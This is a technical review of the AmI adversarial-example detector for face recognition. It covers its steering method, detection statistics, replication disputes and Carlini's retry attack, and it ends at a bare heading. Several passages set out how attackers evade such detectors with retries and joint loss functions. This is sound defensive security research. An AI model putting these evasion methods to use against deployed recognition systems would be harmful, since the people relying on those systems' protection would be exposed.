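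Other details are harder to settle from the paper. As with witness extraction, the formulas don't specify whether a convolutional unit's map gets a single multiplier or a separate one for each position. The three layers without witnesses have no $\mu$ or $\sigma$, and the natural choice is to leave them unchanged. The fully connected layer fc6 has only one witness, for the mouth, so its $\sigma$ is zero and both formulas divide by zero. A programmer has to treat this layer as a special case, and how they do so could matter, because fc6 is close to the output and has 4,096 units.

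Layers with only a few witnesses can also give erratic results. Suppose a layer has two, with activations of 2.0 and 2.1. Then $\sigma$ is 0.05, and a non-witness with an activation of 6 is 79 standard deviations above the mean. It loses 55% of its activation, whereas the usual loss is a few percent. If the witnesses' activations were 1.0 and 3.1, the same non-witness would lose less than 4%.

### How small changes add up over layers

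Even a multiplier of 1.18 could change which person a network names, because the program applies a new one in almost every layer and the effects compound. Over the five witness-rich layers from conv4_1 to conv5_1, a signal that passed only through witnesses, each with a multiplier of 1.18, would become 2.3 times as strong, while one that passed only through non-witnesses with a multiplier of 0.97 would keep 86% of its strength. The ratio between the two would grow from 1.2 after one layer to 2.7 after five. With $\beta$ at 5, the five-layer ratio would be 8.2.

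Real signals mix much more than this, because a unit takes input from many units in the previous layer, most of which are non-witnesses. If witnesses contribute 10 to a unit's sum and non-witnesses contribute 90, the steered sum is 11.8 + 87.3 = 99.1, almost the same as the original 100.

The effect is much larger when contributions nearly cancel. If witnesses contribute 10 and non-witnesses −9, the sum rises from 1 to about 3.1. If the non-witnesses contribute −11, the sum rises from −1 to about 1.1, so a unit that was inactive after ReLU becomes active. Steering can therefore switch some units on or off while leaving most of a layer nearly unchanged. It is most likely to change the predicted person when the top two logits are close, as they are for a low-confidence adversarial example but also for an ordinary photograph of someone with a lookalike in the database.

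### Cropping the other units' maps

The last change applies only to non-witnesses in pooling layers. In pool3, each activation map has 28 by 28 positions. The program removes two positions from every side, which leaves 24 by 24. It then enlarges the map back to 28 by 28 using bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value from a 4-by-4 block of neighbours.

This discards 27% of the positions and magnifies the rest by a sixth. Responses at the centre stay where they were, while those near the new edge move outwards by up to two positions, or about 16 pixels of the input image. The witnesses' maps don't move, so a unit in the next layer that combines witnesses and non-witnesses receives inputs that no longer line up exactly. Tao and colleagues intended this to corrupt the features an attack depends on, and expected that predictions based on eyes, noses and mouths would survive.

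They give sizes only for pool3. The same margin would leave only 9 of the 49 positions in pool5's 7 by 7 maps, so anyone repeating the work needs to check the code for the other layers.

Cropping may matter more than the weakening formula. A reviewer of the paper by Tao and colleagues asked why weakening and strengthening had such different effects, when only the ratio between witnesses and other units should count. The reviewer would be right for a ReLU network without biases if all witnesses shared one multiplier and all non-witnesses shared another. In such a network, multiplying a whole layer by a positive number multiplies all the logits by that number and leaves the predicted class unchanged, so raising the witnesses by 22% would give the same prediction as raising them by 18% and lowering the rest by 3%.

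Against attacks that paste a conspicuous patch onto the photograph, strengthening alone flagged at most 19% of the images, while weakening alone flagged at least 94%. Yet the strengthening formula changes every witness by at least 15%, while the weakening formula typically changes a non-witness by a few percent. The main reason for the difference is probably cropping, which Tao and colleagues counted as part of weakening, though unusually strong weakening in layers with few witnesses could also contribute.

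No experiment in the paper tests cropping by itself. This leaves a gap in the argument for AmI, because cropping hardly depends on the witnesses. Even in conv4_3, the layer with the most witnesses, about nine units in ten are non-witnesses. A researcher could build the steered model with randomly chosen units in place of the witnesses, keeping the number in each layer the same, and crop the maps of all the others. If that detector worked about as well, the labels would have contributed little.

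### The decision rule

AmI runs the original network $F$ and the steered network $F_s$ on the same image and compares the people they name:

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad \arg\max_i F(x)_i \neq \arg\max_i F_s(x)_i.$$

This rule can disagree with the thresholded score that Xu and colleagues used for feature squeezing. Suppose the original network gives one person a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and the strengthened network swaps the two values. AmI flags the image, although the feature-squeezing score would be only 0.04 out of 2. If instead the top person's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.35 and the remainder is spread over many other people, the score would be 1.28. That is above 1.21, the highest threshold that Xu and colleagues set for their best combined detectors, but AmI doesn't flag the image because the top person is the same.

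AmI's rule is simple and needs no threshold, but this leaves an operator no direct way to reduce false alarms. The operator can only change $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ or the cropping, all of which alter the steered network. If the steering is very weak, the two networks always agree and AmI flags nothing. Very strong steering makes them disagree about nearly every image, so AmI has a high detection rate but is useless because it also flags nearly all normal images. Comparing the two lists of probabilities, as feature squeezing does, would let the operator adjust the false positive rate without rebuilding the network.

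### Five possible outcomes

Ma and Ye sort the results by the true label, the original network's prediction and the steered network's prediction. For a photograph of Ann, there are five cases:

| Original network | Steered network | Does AmI flag it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | No | Correct pass |
| Ann | Bea | Yes | False alarm |
| Bea | Ann | Yes | Hit |
| Bea | Cleo | Yes | Hit |
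| Bea | Bea | No | Miss |

The steered network does not have to be right for AmI to detect an attack. In one of Ma and Ye's examples, the original network identified person 441 as person 416. With $\beta$ at 60, the steered network also predicted 416, and AmI missed the attack. With $\beta$ at 5, it predicted 70, which was also wrong, but AmI flagged the image because the two networks disagreed.

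For the same reason, the operator can't use the steered prediction as a correction. A flag shows that the two networks disagree, but not which of them is right, if either is. In the false-alarm case, accepting the steered prediction would replace a correct name with a wrong one.

The last row of the table shows the rule's basic weakness. Agreement is the only evidence AmI uses, so it accepts as harmless any image that fools both networks in the same way. Two networks with the same weights are likely to share many mistakes, especially when the steering is mild. Carlini (2019) got past AmI with images of this kind in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*

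The table also misclassifies some images because it treats every wrong answer by the original network as an attack and every right answer as a harmless image. VGG-Face sometimes misidentifies an ordinary photograph, and if the steered network then gives a different name, the result is counted as a hit although nobody attacked. An attacker may also submit an altered photograph that the original network still identifies correctly. If the steered network gives a different name, this counts as a false alarm, although the operator has caught a failed attack. An evaluation should therefore record how each image was made as well as the three labels.

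### Running costs and responses to a flag

AmI runs each image through both networks, which roughly doubles the computation. The two passes can share almost no work because the first layer already contains a witness, but they can use the same stored copy of the weights. Finding the witness statistics and resizing the maps adds little. Feature squeezing needs more computation because its best combinations of squeezers take three passes on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

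A system's response to a flag should be mild enough for an honest user who has been flagged by mistake. A phone that unlocks by face can ask for a passcode, and a border gate can send the traveller to an officer, but locking an account after one flag would be too harsh.

An operator can also keep a record of flags. Xu and colleagues note that in some security applications an attacker needs only one success, so defence seems to depend on noticing the failures that come before it. Several flags from one client within a few minutes are better evidence of an attack than a single flag, and the operator can then limit further attempts. This works only if the attacker has to test images on the operator's system. Someone with copies of both networks can test images privately and submit only one that passes.

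## Measuring detection and choosing the settings

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks against VGG-Face, using 100 adversarial images per attack. AmI flagged 94% of these images on average. It also flagged 9.91% of harmless photographs from the VGG Face data and 8.97% of a sample from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs. Feature squeezing flagged 55% of the adversarial images, 23.32% of the harmless VGG Face photographs and 28.43% of the CelebA sample.

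### Results for each attack

Two of the attacks add a conspicuous patch or pair of glasses to the face. The others are FGSM, BIM and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives two figures for each targeted attack because Tao and colleagues tried two targets, the first label in the network's list and the label after the correct one. The last two columns show AmI with half of its steering switched off. "Weakening only" includes the cropping of non-witness maps.

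| Share flagged (%) | AmI | Feature squeezing | Strengthening only | Weakening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97, 98 | 77, 71 | 8, 19 | 94, 97 |
| Glasses | 85, 85 | 73, 58 | 16, 19 | 71, 76 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ | 91, 95 | 68, 65 | 90, 94 | 83, 89 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | 99, 99 | 60, 50 | 97, 100 | 99, 97 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ | 97, 100 | 42, 37 | 76, 87 | 97, 96 |
| FGSM | 91 | 36 | 46 | 86 |
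| BIM | 90 | 20 | 41 | 87 |
| Average | 94 | 55 | 58 | 89 |
| Harmless photographs | 9.91 | 23.32 | 2.33 | 7.87 |

AmI detected more adversarial images than feature squeezing from every attack and raised fewer false alarms, so it did better however one weighs the two kinds of error. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to feature squeezing. A threshold set on faces by Xu and colleagues' 5% rule should have given a false positive rate near 5%, so Tao and colleagues probably used a threshold or squeezers that suited other images. A higher threshold would not have let feature squeezing match AmI, because it would have lowered the detection rate along with the false positive rate, but different squeezers might have helped.

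The samples are small, so the measured rates are imprecise. With 100 images, a measured detection rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%. Tao and colleagues don't give the number of harmless VGG Face photographs, but all ten false positive rates they report for that collection match a whole number of photographs out of 343. AmI's 9.91% is therefore probably 34 out of 343, and the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 14%.

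### How often is an alarm right?

The answer depends on how common attacks are. If a share $p$ of all images is adversarial, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the operator checks 100,000 images. AmI catches 94 of the 100 adversarial images and raises about 9,900 false alarms on the rest, so about 1% of its alarms are correct. Catching all 100 would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.094%, about a hundredth of the published rate.

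In a test with equal numbers of harmless and adversarial images, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use the term "base rate fallacy" for judging a detector without allowing for how rare attacks are. They surveyed researchers who had written security papers, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the mistake is common in the field.

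A high false positive rate is easier to tolerate where a flag does little harm. At a rate of 10%, someone who unlocks a phone by face 50 times a day would have to type the passcode about five extra times, which may be acceptable, but a border gate would send one in ten honest travellers to an officer.

### What strengthening and weakening contribute

Weakening and cropping the non-witness units accounted for most of AmI's detection of the patch and glasses attacks, although strengthening the witnesses most directly reflects the method's main idea. Adding strengthening to weakening raised the average detection rate from 89% to 94%, but also caused about seven more false alarms in 343 photographs. The largest gains were on the glasses attacks.

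Against the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack, by contrast, strengthening alone caught 97% and 100% of the adversarial images while flagging only about 8 of the 343 harmless photographs. An operator who faced only this attack would do better without the weakening.

Tao and colleagues also rebuilt the steered network four times, each time leaving out one attribute's witnesses.

| Witnesses left out | Average detection rate | False positive rate |
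|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 9.91% |
| Left eye | 92% | 18.37% |
| Right eye | 90% | 18.08% |
| Nose | 93% | 27.41% |
| Mouth | 91% | 20.99% |

"Attacks Meet Interpretability" concludes that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses, because leaving out the witnesses for a facial feature lowered the detection rate by less than five points in most cases. The false positive rate leads to the opposite conclusion, since it roughly doubled when either eye or the mouth was left out and nearly tripled when the nose was.

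This result is the paper's best evidence that the witnesses matter, since it suggests that the steered network cannot keep naming ordinary photographs as before without them. But weakening becomes erratic in layers with few witnesses, so leaving out any 72 witnesses might have done as much harm as leaving out the 72 for the nose.

Tao and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen units, so it is also unclear how much of the 94% a detector would achieve without using information about faces.

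### Images near a decision boundary

AmI's results have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve eyes or noses. An attack that minimises the perturbation stops soon after the label changes, so the resulting image lies close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes score equally. Any sizeable change to the network shifts this boundary and may put the image on the other side, whichever units the designer strengthened.

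The ablation fits this quite well. Strengthening alone is the milder change, judging by its low false positive rate. It still flipped nearly all the $L_2$ examples, whose attack minimises distance, but few of the patched images, for which the attacker has no reason to stop early. This interpretation assumes that Tao and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attacks with a $\kappa$ near 0, which they don't state. Carlini got past AmI with high-confidence examples, which also fits.

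Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, built a detector on the same reasoning. They made many copies of a network with small random changes, called mutants, and threw away any mutant with less than 90% of the original's accuracy. An image's label change rate is the share of mutants that disagree with the original network $f$:

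$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|},$$

where $F$ is the set of mutants. One of their two best kinds of mutation reverses the sign of the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the average label change rate over 500 such mutants. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary.

| Images | MNIST, 5% of neurons changed | CIFAR-10, 0.7% of neurons changed |
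|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, wrongly labelled | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | 27.7% | 41.2% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 54.4% |

Nobody attacked the images in the second row, yet mutants changed their labels about as often as they changed those of Carlini–Wagner examples. A high label change rate therefore indicates that the network's answer is fragile, not necessarily that the image was attacked. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every wrongly labelled image as adversarial.

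To classify a new image, their program tries mutants one at a time until a statistical test can place the label change rate above or below a threshold, which they set from ordinary images. On MNIST, this took 74 mutants on average, and the detection rate was 96.4% with a false positive rate of 10.3%. On CIFAR-10, it took 86 mutants on average, and the detection rate was 90.6% with a false positive rate of 26%. The MNIST rates are about the same as AmI's on faces, although this detector uses no concepts. An earlier method, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), randomly altered the image instead of the network. It separated FGSM images from ordinary ones slightly better than mutants did, but Carlini–Wagner images less well.

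AmI resembles this method with a single, carefully designed mutant. At the rates in the table, a single random mutant would catch roughly 35% to 55% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and flag 7% of correctly labelled images. AmI caught far more attacks with only slightly more false alarms, which suggests that its changes are more effective than random ones. But the results are hard to compare, because AmI was tested on a face recognition network and the random mutants on a network for tiny photographs of objects. Testing random mutants of VGG-Face on the same images that Tao and colleagues used would give a much better comparison.

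### Problems with the boundary explanation

Many changes fail to flip an adversarial image's label. On MNIST, even the strongest mutants in the table left 72% of Carlini–Wagner labels unchanged. There is also a theoretical reason to expect few flips from random changes to the image. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that random noise is an inefficient way to find a nearby boundary when an image has many dimensions, assuming the boundary is locally flat.

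Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary helps push the image across it. With $n$ input values, this part is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the noise's length, or 1/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise 100 times as long as the distance to the boundary would therefore push the image across about once in 20,000 tries. So an image can be very close to a boundary and still be hard to push across by chance. The calculation doesn't apply directly to AmI, because steering changes the network, not the image.

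Some adversarial images are not especially close to a decision boundary. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that the average distance to the nearest boundary on CIFAR-10 was 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for ordinary ones. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can move an image well past the boundary.

Roth and colleagues could detect these images anyway. They added noise to each image many times and recorded how the gaps between the logits changed. The noise tended to shift an adversarial image's logits back towards the true class, while the shift for an ordinary image had no particular direction. For a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, this test detected 99.9% of PGD images with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The true class rarely became the top prediction again, though, so a detector that relies on the label changing, as AmI does, would have missed most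 of this evidence.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) also reports that ordinary photographs lie close to the boundary of some wrong class. When an attacker makes an adversarial image resistant to random noise, the image ends up further from the boundary than ordinary photographs are. The boundary explanation works much better for attacks that minimise the $L_2$ distance, and *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) uses it to explain why the network's output is unusually sensitive to small changes in the images these attacks produce.

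BIM is nearly the same as PGD, and AmI caught 90% of BIM images. Nearness to a boundary therefore may not explain all of AmI's success, although this depends on the number and size of the steps Tao and colleagues used.

### Testing images far from the boundary

The direct way to test the boundary explanation is to continue attacks until the classifier is more confident in the wrong class and see whether detection falls. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for text classifiers in *ADDMU*. They noticed that the usual attacks stop as soon as the label changes, and that a leading detector mostly caught examples where the top two classes had similar probabilities. They then let the attacks continue until the wrong class reached a set probability, 0.9 on most datasets. Human raters judged that the resulting sentences kept their original meaning about as well as the usual adversarial sentences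 did.

On the new examples, that detector lost much of its power, but its area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.73 and 0.85, well above chance. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right, fell to between 31 and 48. Yin and colleagues call this worse than random guessing because a coin toss would score 50, but that is a little harsh given the area under the curve.

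*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares the two explanations more directly. It scores an image by how consistently an image classifier labels altered copies of it, and compares this score with the probability of the top class.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Consistency (area under ROC curve) | Top-class probability (area under ROC curve) |
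|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.023 |

The right-hand column is far below 0.5 because PGD makes the network give the wrong answer with extremely high confidence. Consistency still separated attacked images from ordinary ones, so it must measure something besides low confidence. It worked less well against stronger attacks, which the boundary explanation predicts. Both scores did worse than measuring how far the altered copies moved the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which scored 0.89 to 0.94.

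The same approach would suit AmI. A researcher could run the Carlini–Wagner attack on VGG-Face with $\kappa$ at 0, 5, 10 and 20 and report the detection rate for each value. Grouping harmless and adversarial images by the gap between their top two logits would also help. If AmI flagged both kinds equally often within each group, it would only be measuring that gap, which the operator could calculate directly from the logits.

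A detector can also use the distance to the boundary directly. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as the image changes. If the top class's lead is too large to disappear within a distance $\varepsilon$, no boundary is that close. A successful attack of size $\varepsilon$ must end within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, because the correctly labelled original is on the other side. Flagging every image that might be that close therefore catches every such attack. This guarantee is proven, rather than estimated, if the network is built so that the limit is known exactly. The detector also flags any harmless image that fails the same check, and the proof doesn't cover these false alarms.

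### Repeating the experiments

AmI's parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours the most active witnesses, and its published value is 60. Ma and colleagues tried to reproduce AmI's results in 2023 with the published code and data, and Ma and Ye extended the work in 2025. With $\beta$ at 60, they obtained much lower detection rates than the published ones. They could match the published rates only by choosing a separate $\beta$ for almost every attack.

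| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next label | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first label | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next label | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high published rates came from tuning $\beta$. The exact matches are weak evidence for this, because lowering $\beta$ makes the steering steadily stronger, and trying enough values can probably produce almost any detection rate above the one at $\beta = 60$. An operator couldn't use the matched values anyway, since nobody knows in advance which attack is coming.

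The ablation also gives a reason to doubt that $\beta$ alone explains the replication's lower detection rates. It affects only the strengthening step, and in 2018 weakening alone caught 94% and 97% of the patch attacks. If weakening had worked the same way in the replication, the rates at $\beta = 60$ should not have been as low as 19% and 40%. In all six rows, the replicated rate lies between the 2018 rates for strengthening alone and weakening alone. The released code, or the way Ma and Ye ran it, may therefore weaken or crop the non-witnesses less than the version that Tao and colleagues tested. Running the weakening step by itself would test this.

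The table omits false positive rates, so the matched values may look better than they are. When Ma and Ye reran Carlini's attack with $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that VGG-Face still named correctly, or 92%. With $\beta$ at 60, it flagged 10 of 4,251, or 0.2%. These images came from an attack program, so the rates may differ for ordinary photographs. Still, 0.2% is far below the published 9.91%, which also suggests that the replicated steering was milder than the original at the same $\beta$.

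The results also changed with the software when Ma and Ye ran AmI under different operating systems and with two deep learning frameworks. AmI detected two of three adversarial images with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and none of four with Caffe on Linux. One image of person 1997 fooled VGG-Face in the same way in all three set-ups, but AmI missed it only with Caffe.

These numbers are far too small to estimate how much the software matters. The operating system's contribution is also unclear, because the 2023 paper attributes what appear to be the same Caffe results to Windows. Ma and Ye suspect that the Caffe and PyTorch copies of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. That is plausible, since with PyTorch on Windows the original network correctly named two people whom it misidentified in the other set-ups. Small differences in how each framework prepares or resizes an image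 could also change the result for an adversarial image that only just fools the network.

### Choosing the settings

Tao and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the strengthening factor on 100 harmless images that were not in the test set. Keeping the two sets apart was right, but harmless images alone can't determine the settings, because no steering at all would always score best on them. The operator first has to decide what false positive rate is tolerable, given how common attacks are and the consequences of a flag, and then find the strongest steering that stays within that rate.

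*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) follows this order. It sets its detectors' thresholds for a target false positive rate of 5% on harmless images, then measures a rate of about 4% on held-out images.

A hundred harmless images are too few to check a strict limit on the false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ such images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 images. To be confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

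Finding witnesses, choosing settings and testing should each use different images, and in face recognition it is safer if those images also show different people. *Learning to Verify* (2026) divides its training data into four separate parts and keeps the official test set for the final evaluation. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% at least partly let training or design use information that would not be available in practice. Choosing a threshold on the test data is a related mistake.

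The settings have to stay fixed once testing begins, with the same $\beta$ for every attack. If a designer uses some attacks to choose among settings with the same false positive rate, the final test should include attacks of a different kind. For example, after tuning on PGD, it would not be enough to test only on BIM.

Each detection rate should be reported with the false positive rate measured at exactly the same settings. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. A single summary such as the area under the ROC curve is not enough because, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) points out, it gives no useful limit on a system's errors under attack. For AmI, a designer can try several values of $\beta$ and report both rates for each.

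Accuracy for the classifier and detector together is also useful, because it shows how much accuracy on ordinary images is lost in exchange for protection. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports it for a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 92.49% of ordinary images and none of those attacked with PGD. Adding a detector set to a 5% false positive rate lowers accuracy on ordinary images to 88.70% and raises it on attacked images to 99.27%, counting a flagged attack as a success.

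Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers should state every attack setting and release their code with the trained model they tested. For AmI, that would include the value of $\kappa$, the list of witnesses, the amount of cropping in each pooling layer and the framework version. With those details, Ma and Ye could have checked whether they were running the same detector.

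## Testing the detector against an attacker who responds to it

All of AmI's published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade it. But an attacker can try another image if the first is detected, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can search for an image that passes it. Carlini tested AmI in 2019 and got past it every time just by trying again.

### Carlini's test

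The attack repeats four steps:

1. Choose a wrong person at random.
2. Using only the original network, make a high-confidence adversarial example that this network identifies as that person.
3. Run the image through both the original network and the steered one.
4. Stop if both make the same mistake. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Carlini's attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Tao and colleagues gave him this limit privately, as their paper has no threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini notes that most earlier work allowed 8/255, about three times as much. A tighter limit helps the defender, and an attack that works within it also works within a looser one.

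The attack always succeeded, with a median of 25 tries. It was untargeted, and Carlini's conclusion covers only untargeted attacks. Such an attack is enough for someone who wants to avoid recognition or to pass as any employee at a door, but not for someone who has to unlock a particular person's phone.

### What a median of 25 tries means

Let $q$ be the probability that a single attack image passes AmI. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ images passes is

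$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Setting this to one half at $n = 25$ gives $q = 1 - 2^{-1/25}$, or about 2.7%. AmI therefore did not stop any attacker, even though it flagged about 97% of the individual images.

| Tries | Chance that at least one image passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.6% |

Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 97% and 100% against the Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ attack. At a 97% detection rate, the median number of tries needed to evade the detector would be 23. Carlini's result is therefore compatible with theirs, although the two attacks may have used different settings.

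The tries may not be fully independent, because some photographs are probably easier to disguise than others, and some people in the database easier to imitate. Carlini gives only the median, so in that case the 2.7% figure describes a typical photograph, and the average over all attack images could be quite different.

The estimate is also some evidence against the idea that AmI mainly detects images near a decision boundary. Carlini's images were high-confidence examples, which should lie further from the boundary, yet AmI seems to have flagged nearly all of them, and the attack got past it by retrying.

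### When a limit on tries helps

Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. The attacker makes each image without using AmI, but then uses AmI's verdict to decide which image to keep. The attack therefore needs to know only whether each image passed the detector.

If the attacker can get this information only by submitting images to the operator's system, limiting the number of tries helps. A door system that alerts a guard after three flags would let this attacker in about 8% of the time. The count has to carry over from day to day, because if it resets every night, an attacker with three tries a day has an even chance of getting in within nine days.

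Limits also affect honest users. At AmI's published false positive rate of 9.91%, about one user in 1,000 would get three false alarms in a row if the alarms were independent. The real number is probably higher, because a face that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another.

A limit on queries doesn't stop an attacker who has a private copy of both networks. Carlini could run the test because Tao and colleagues released their code.

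An attacker who knows the method but not the operator's list of witnesses could build a substitute detector, since extracting witnesses takes only ten base images and no training. It is unclear how often an image that passes the substitute would also pass the real detector. If half of these images did, the attacker would need about two submissions on average to get one through.

### The dispute over missed cases

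Ma and Ye object that Carlini evaluated AmI only on images that both networks misidentified in the same way. This is a fair criticism of one number, the 0% detection rate that Carlini reports for AmI. The procedure discards every image that AmI flags, so any detector that misses at least one image would also score 0%.

Despite this objection, AmI is still inadequate as a security measure. An attacker needs only one image to pass and can throw the others away, so a security test has to measure whether the attacker eventually succeeds and how many tries it takes. A median of 25 tries is a minor inconvenience. If AmI let through one attack image in a million, the median would be about 693,000 tries, and retrying would be impractical for many attackers.

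Ma and Ye also write, mistakenly, that AmI's test set contained only adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues reported false positive rates for two collections of ordinary photographs.

### The rerun with stronger steering

Ma and Ye's main reply is that AmI can detect Carlini's examples if the operator changes $\beta$, which controls how strongly AmI favours the most active witnesses. Ma and colleagues first made this argument in a paper they posted in October 2023 and withdrew nine days later. In the 2025 version, Ma and Ye used Carlini's code, which sets $\beta$ to its default of 60, and found three images for which both networks gave the same wrong name. When they lowered $\beta$ to 5, which steered one network more strongly, AmI flagged all three. For a photograph of person 202, for example, both networks had named person 1674, but at a $\beta$ of 5 the steered network named person 1484.

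This doesn't show that AmI with a $\beta$ of 5 resists the attack. The three images had been selected for passing the detector at a different setting. Almost any large change to the steered network would probably have made it disagree with the original network on these images. An attacker facing the new detector would repeat the four steps using its verdicts, but Ma and Ye did not report such an attack.

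The stronger setting also makes AmI unusable. The table below regroups Ma and Ye's counts by whether the original network named the right person.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network right | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Flagged among these | 10 | 4,948 |
| Original network wrong | 13 | 1,320 |
| Flagged among these | 10 | 1,320 |
| All images | 4,264 | 6,705 |

The detector would be usable only if the rate for ordinary photographs were far lower than the 92% in the right-hand column.

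Indiscriminate flagging doesn't fully explain the result. If AmI had flagged the wrongly named images at the same 92% rate, it would have missed about 107 of the 1,320, but it missed none. The true miss rate is therefore probably below 0.23%, which would raise the median for Carlini's procedure to at least 300 tries. Strong steering changes so many predictions that two networks rarely agree on a wrong name by chance, but an adaptive attacker doesn't have to rely on chance.

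The counts are hard to interpret. Changing $\beta$ can't affect the original network, yet its errors rise from 13 at a $\beta$ of 60 to 1,320 at the other setting. Ma and Ye write that they started 6,705 attacks at 60 and carried out 4,264 successfully, but they don't explain what happened to the other 2,441. If both columns cover the same images, 1,307 of those 2,441 fooled the original network. That is 54%, compared with 0.3% of the images that Ma and Ye counted at 60. The column for 60 would then leave out nearly all the successful adversarial examples, and AmI's miss rate at that setting would be unknown.

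The original network was also right surprisingly often. Carlini's program is meant to produce images that this network misidentifies with high confidence, so the network should be wrong on nearly all of them. A difference in software might explain this. Ma and Ye ran the networks in Caffe, which Carlini preferred not to use. If the program made its images for a copy of VGG-Face in another framework, many of them may not have transferred to the Caffe version.

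### One objective for both networks

Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks to be much more efficient than retrying and just as reliable. Neither Carlini nor Ma and Ye ran one, but its design would closely follow that of an attack on a similar detector.

The detector that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 uses dropout. It runs an image through the network many times, switching off different units at random each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. It caught 75% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then combined the classifier and the detector's score into a single function and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60%.

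They traced this failure to the score, which used probabilities instead of logits, so that no single constant $c$ worked for the search. They dropped the score and looked for an image that many fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all label as the target. If every copy agrees, the predictions don't vary and the detector doesn't flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

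AmI compares only two networks, and neither is random, so the attacker needs just two terms. For a wrong person $t$, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell_F(x') + \ell_{F_s}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $F$ is the original network, $F_s$ is the steered one, and each term is the Carlini–Wagner loss $\ell$, computed from that network's logits. A term is negative when its network names person $t$. If both are negative, both networks name $t$ and AmI accepts the image.

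The lower limit of $-\kappa$ on each term stops the attacker's program from continually increasing the original network's confidence while neglecting the steered network. Without it, the terms could be −20 and +10, which sum to −10 even though AmI would flag the image. With $\kappa$ at 5, neither term can fall below −5, so a sum of −6 means that each term is −1 or lower and the attack has succeeded. In general, a sum below $-\kappa$ guarantees success.

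In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. (They maximise the loss, whereas the objective above gets smaller as the attack improves.) With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may return images that the detector catches.

A step that improves one of the two terms can still worsen the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues addressed this in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) by removing from one gradient the part that lies along the other, so that a step against the detector does not undo progress against the classifier. Their method evaded four detectors completely.

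For an untargeted attack, the evaluator should run the search separately for several incorrect identities and keep the best result. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence that has a separate detector for each class. Its designers had tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once, which is harder than necessary because only the detector for the predicted class matters. Attacking one class at a time reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%.

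### Getting useful gradients through the steering

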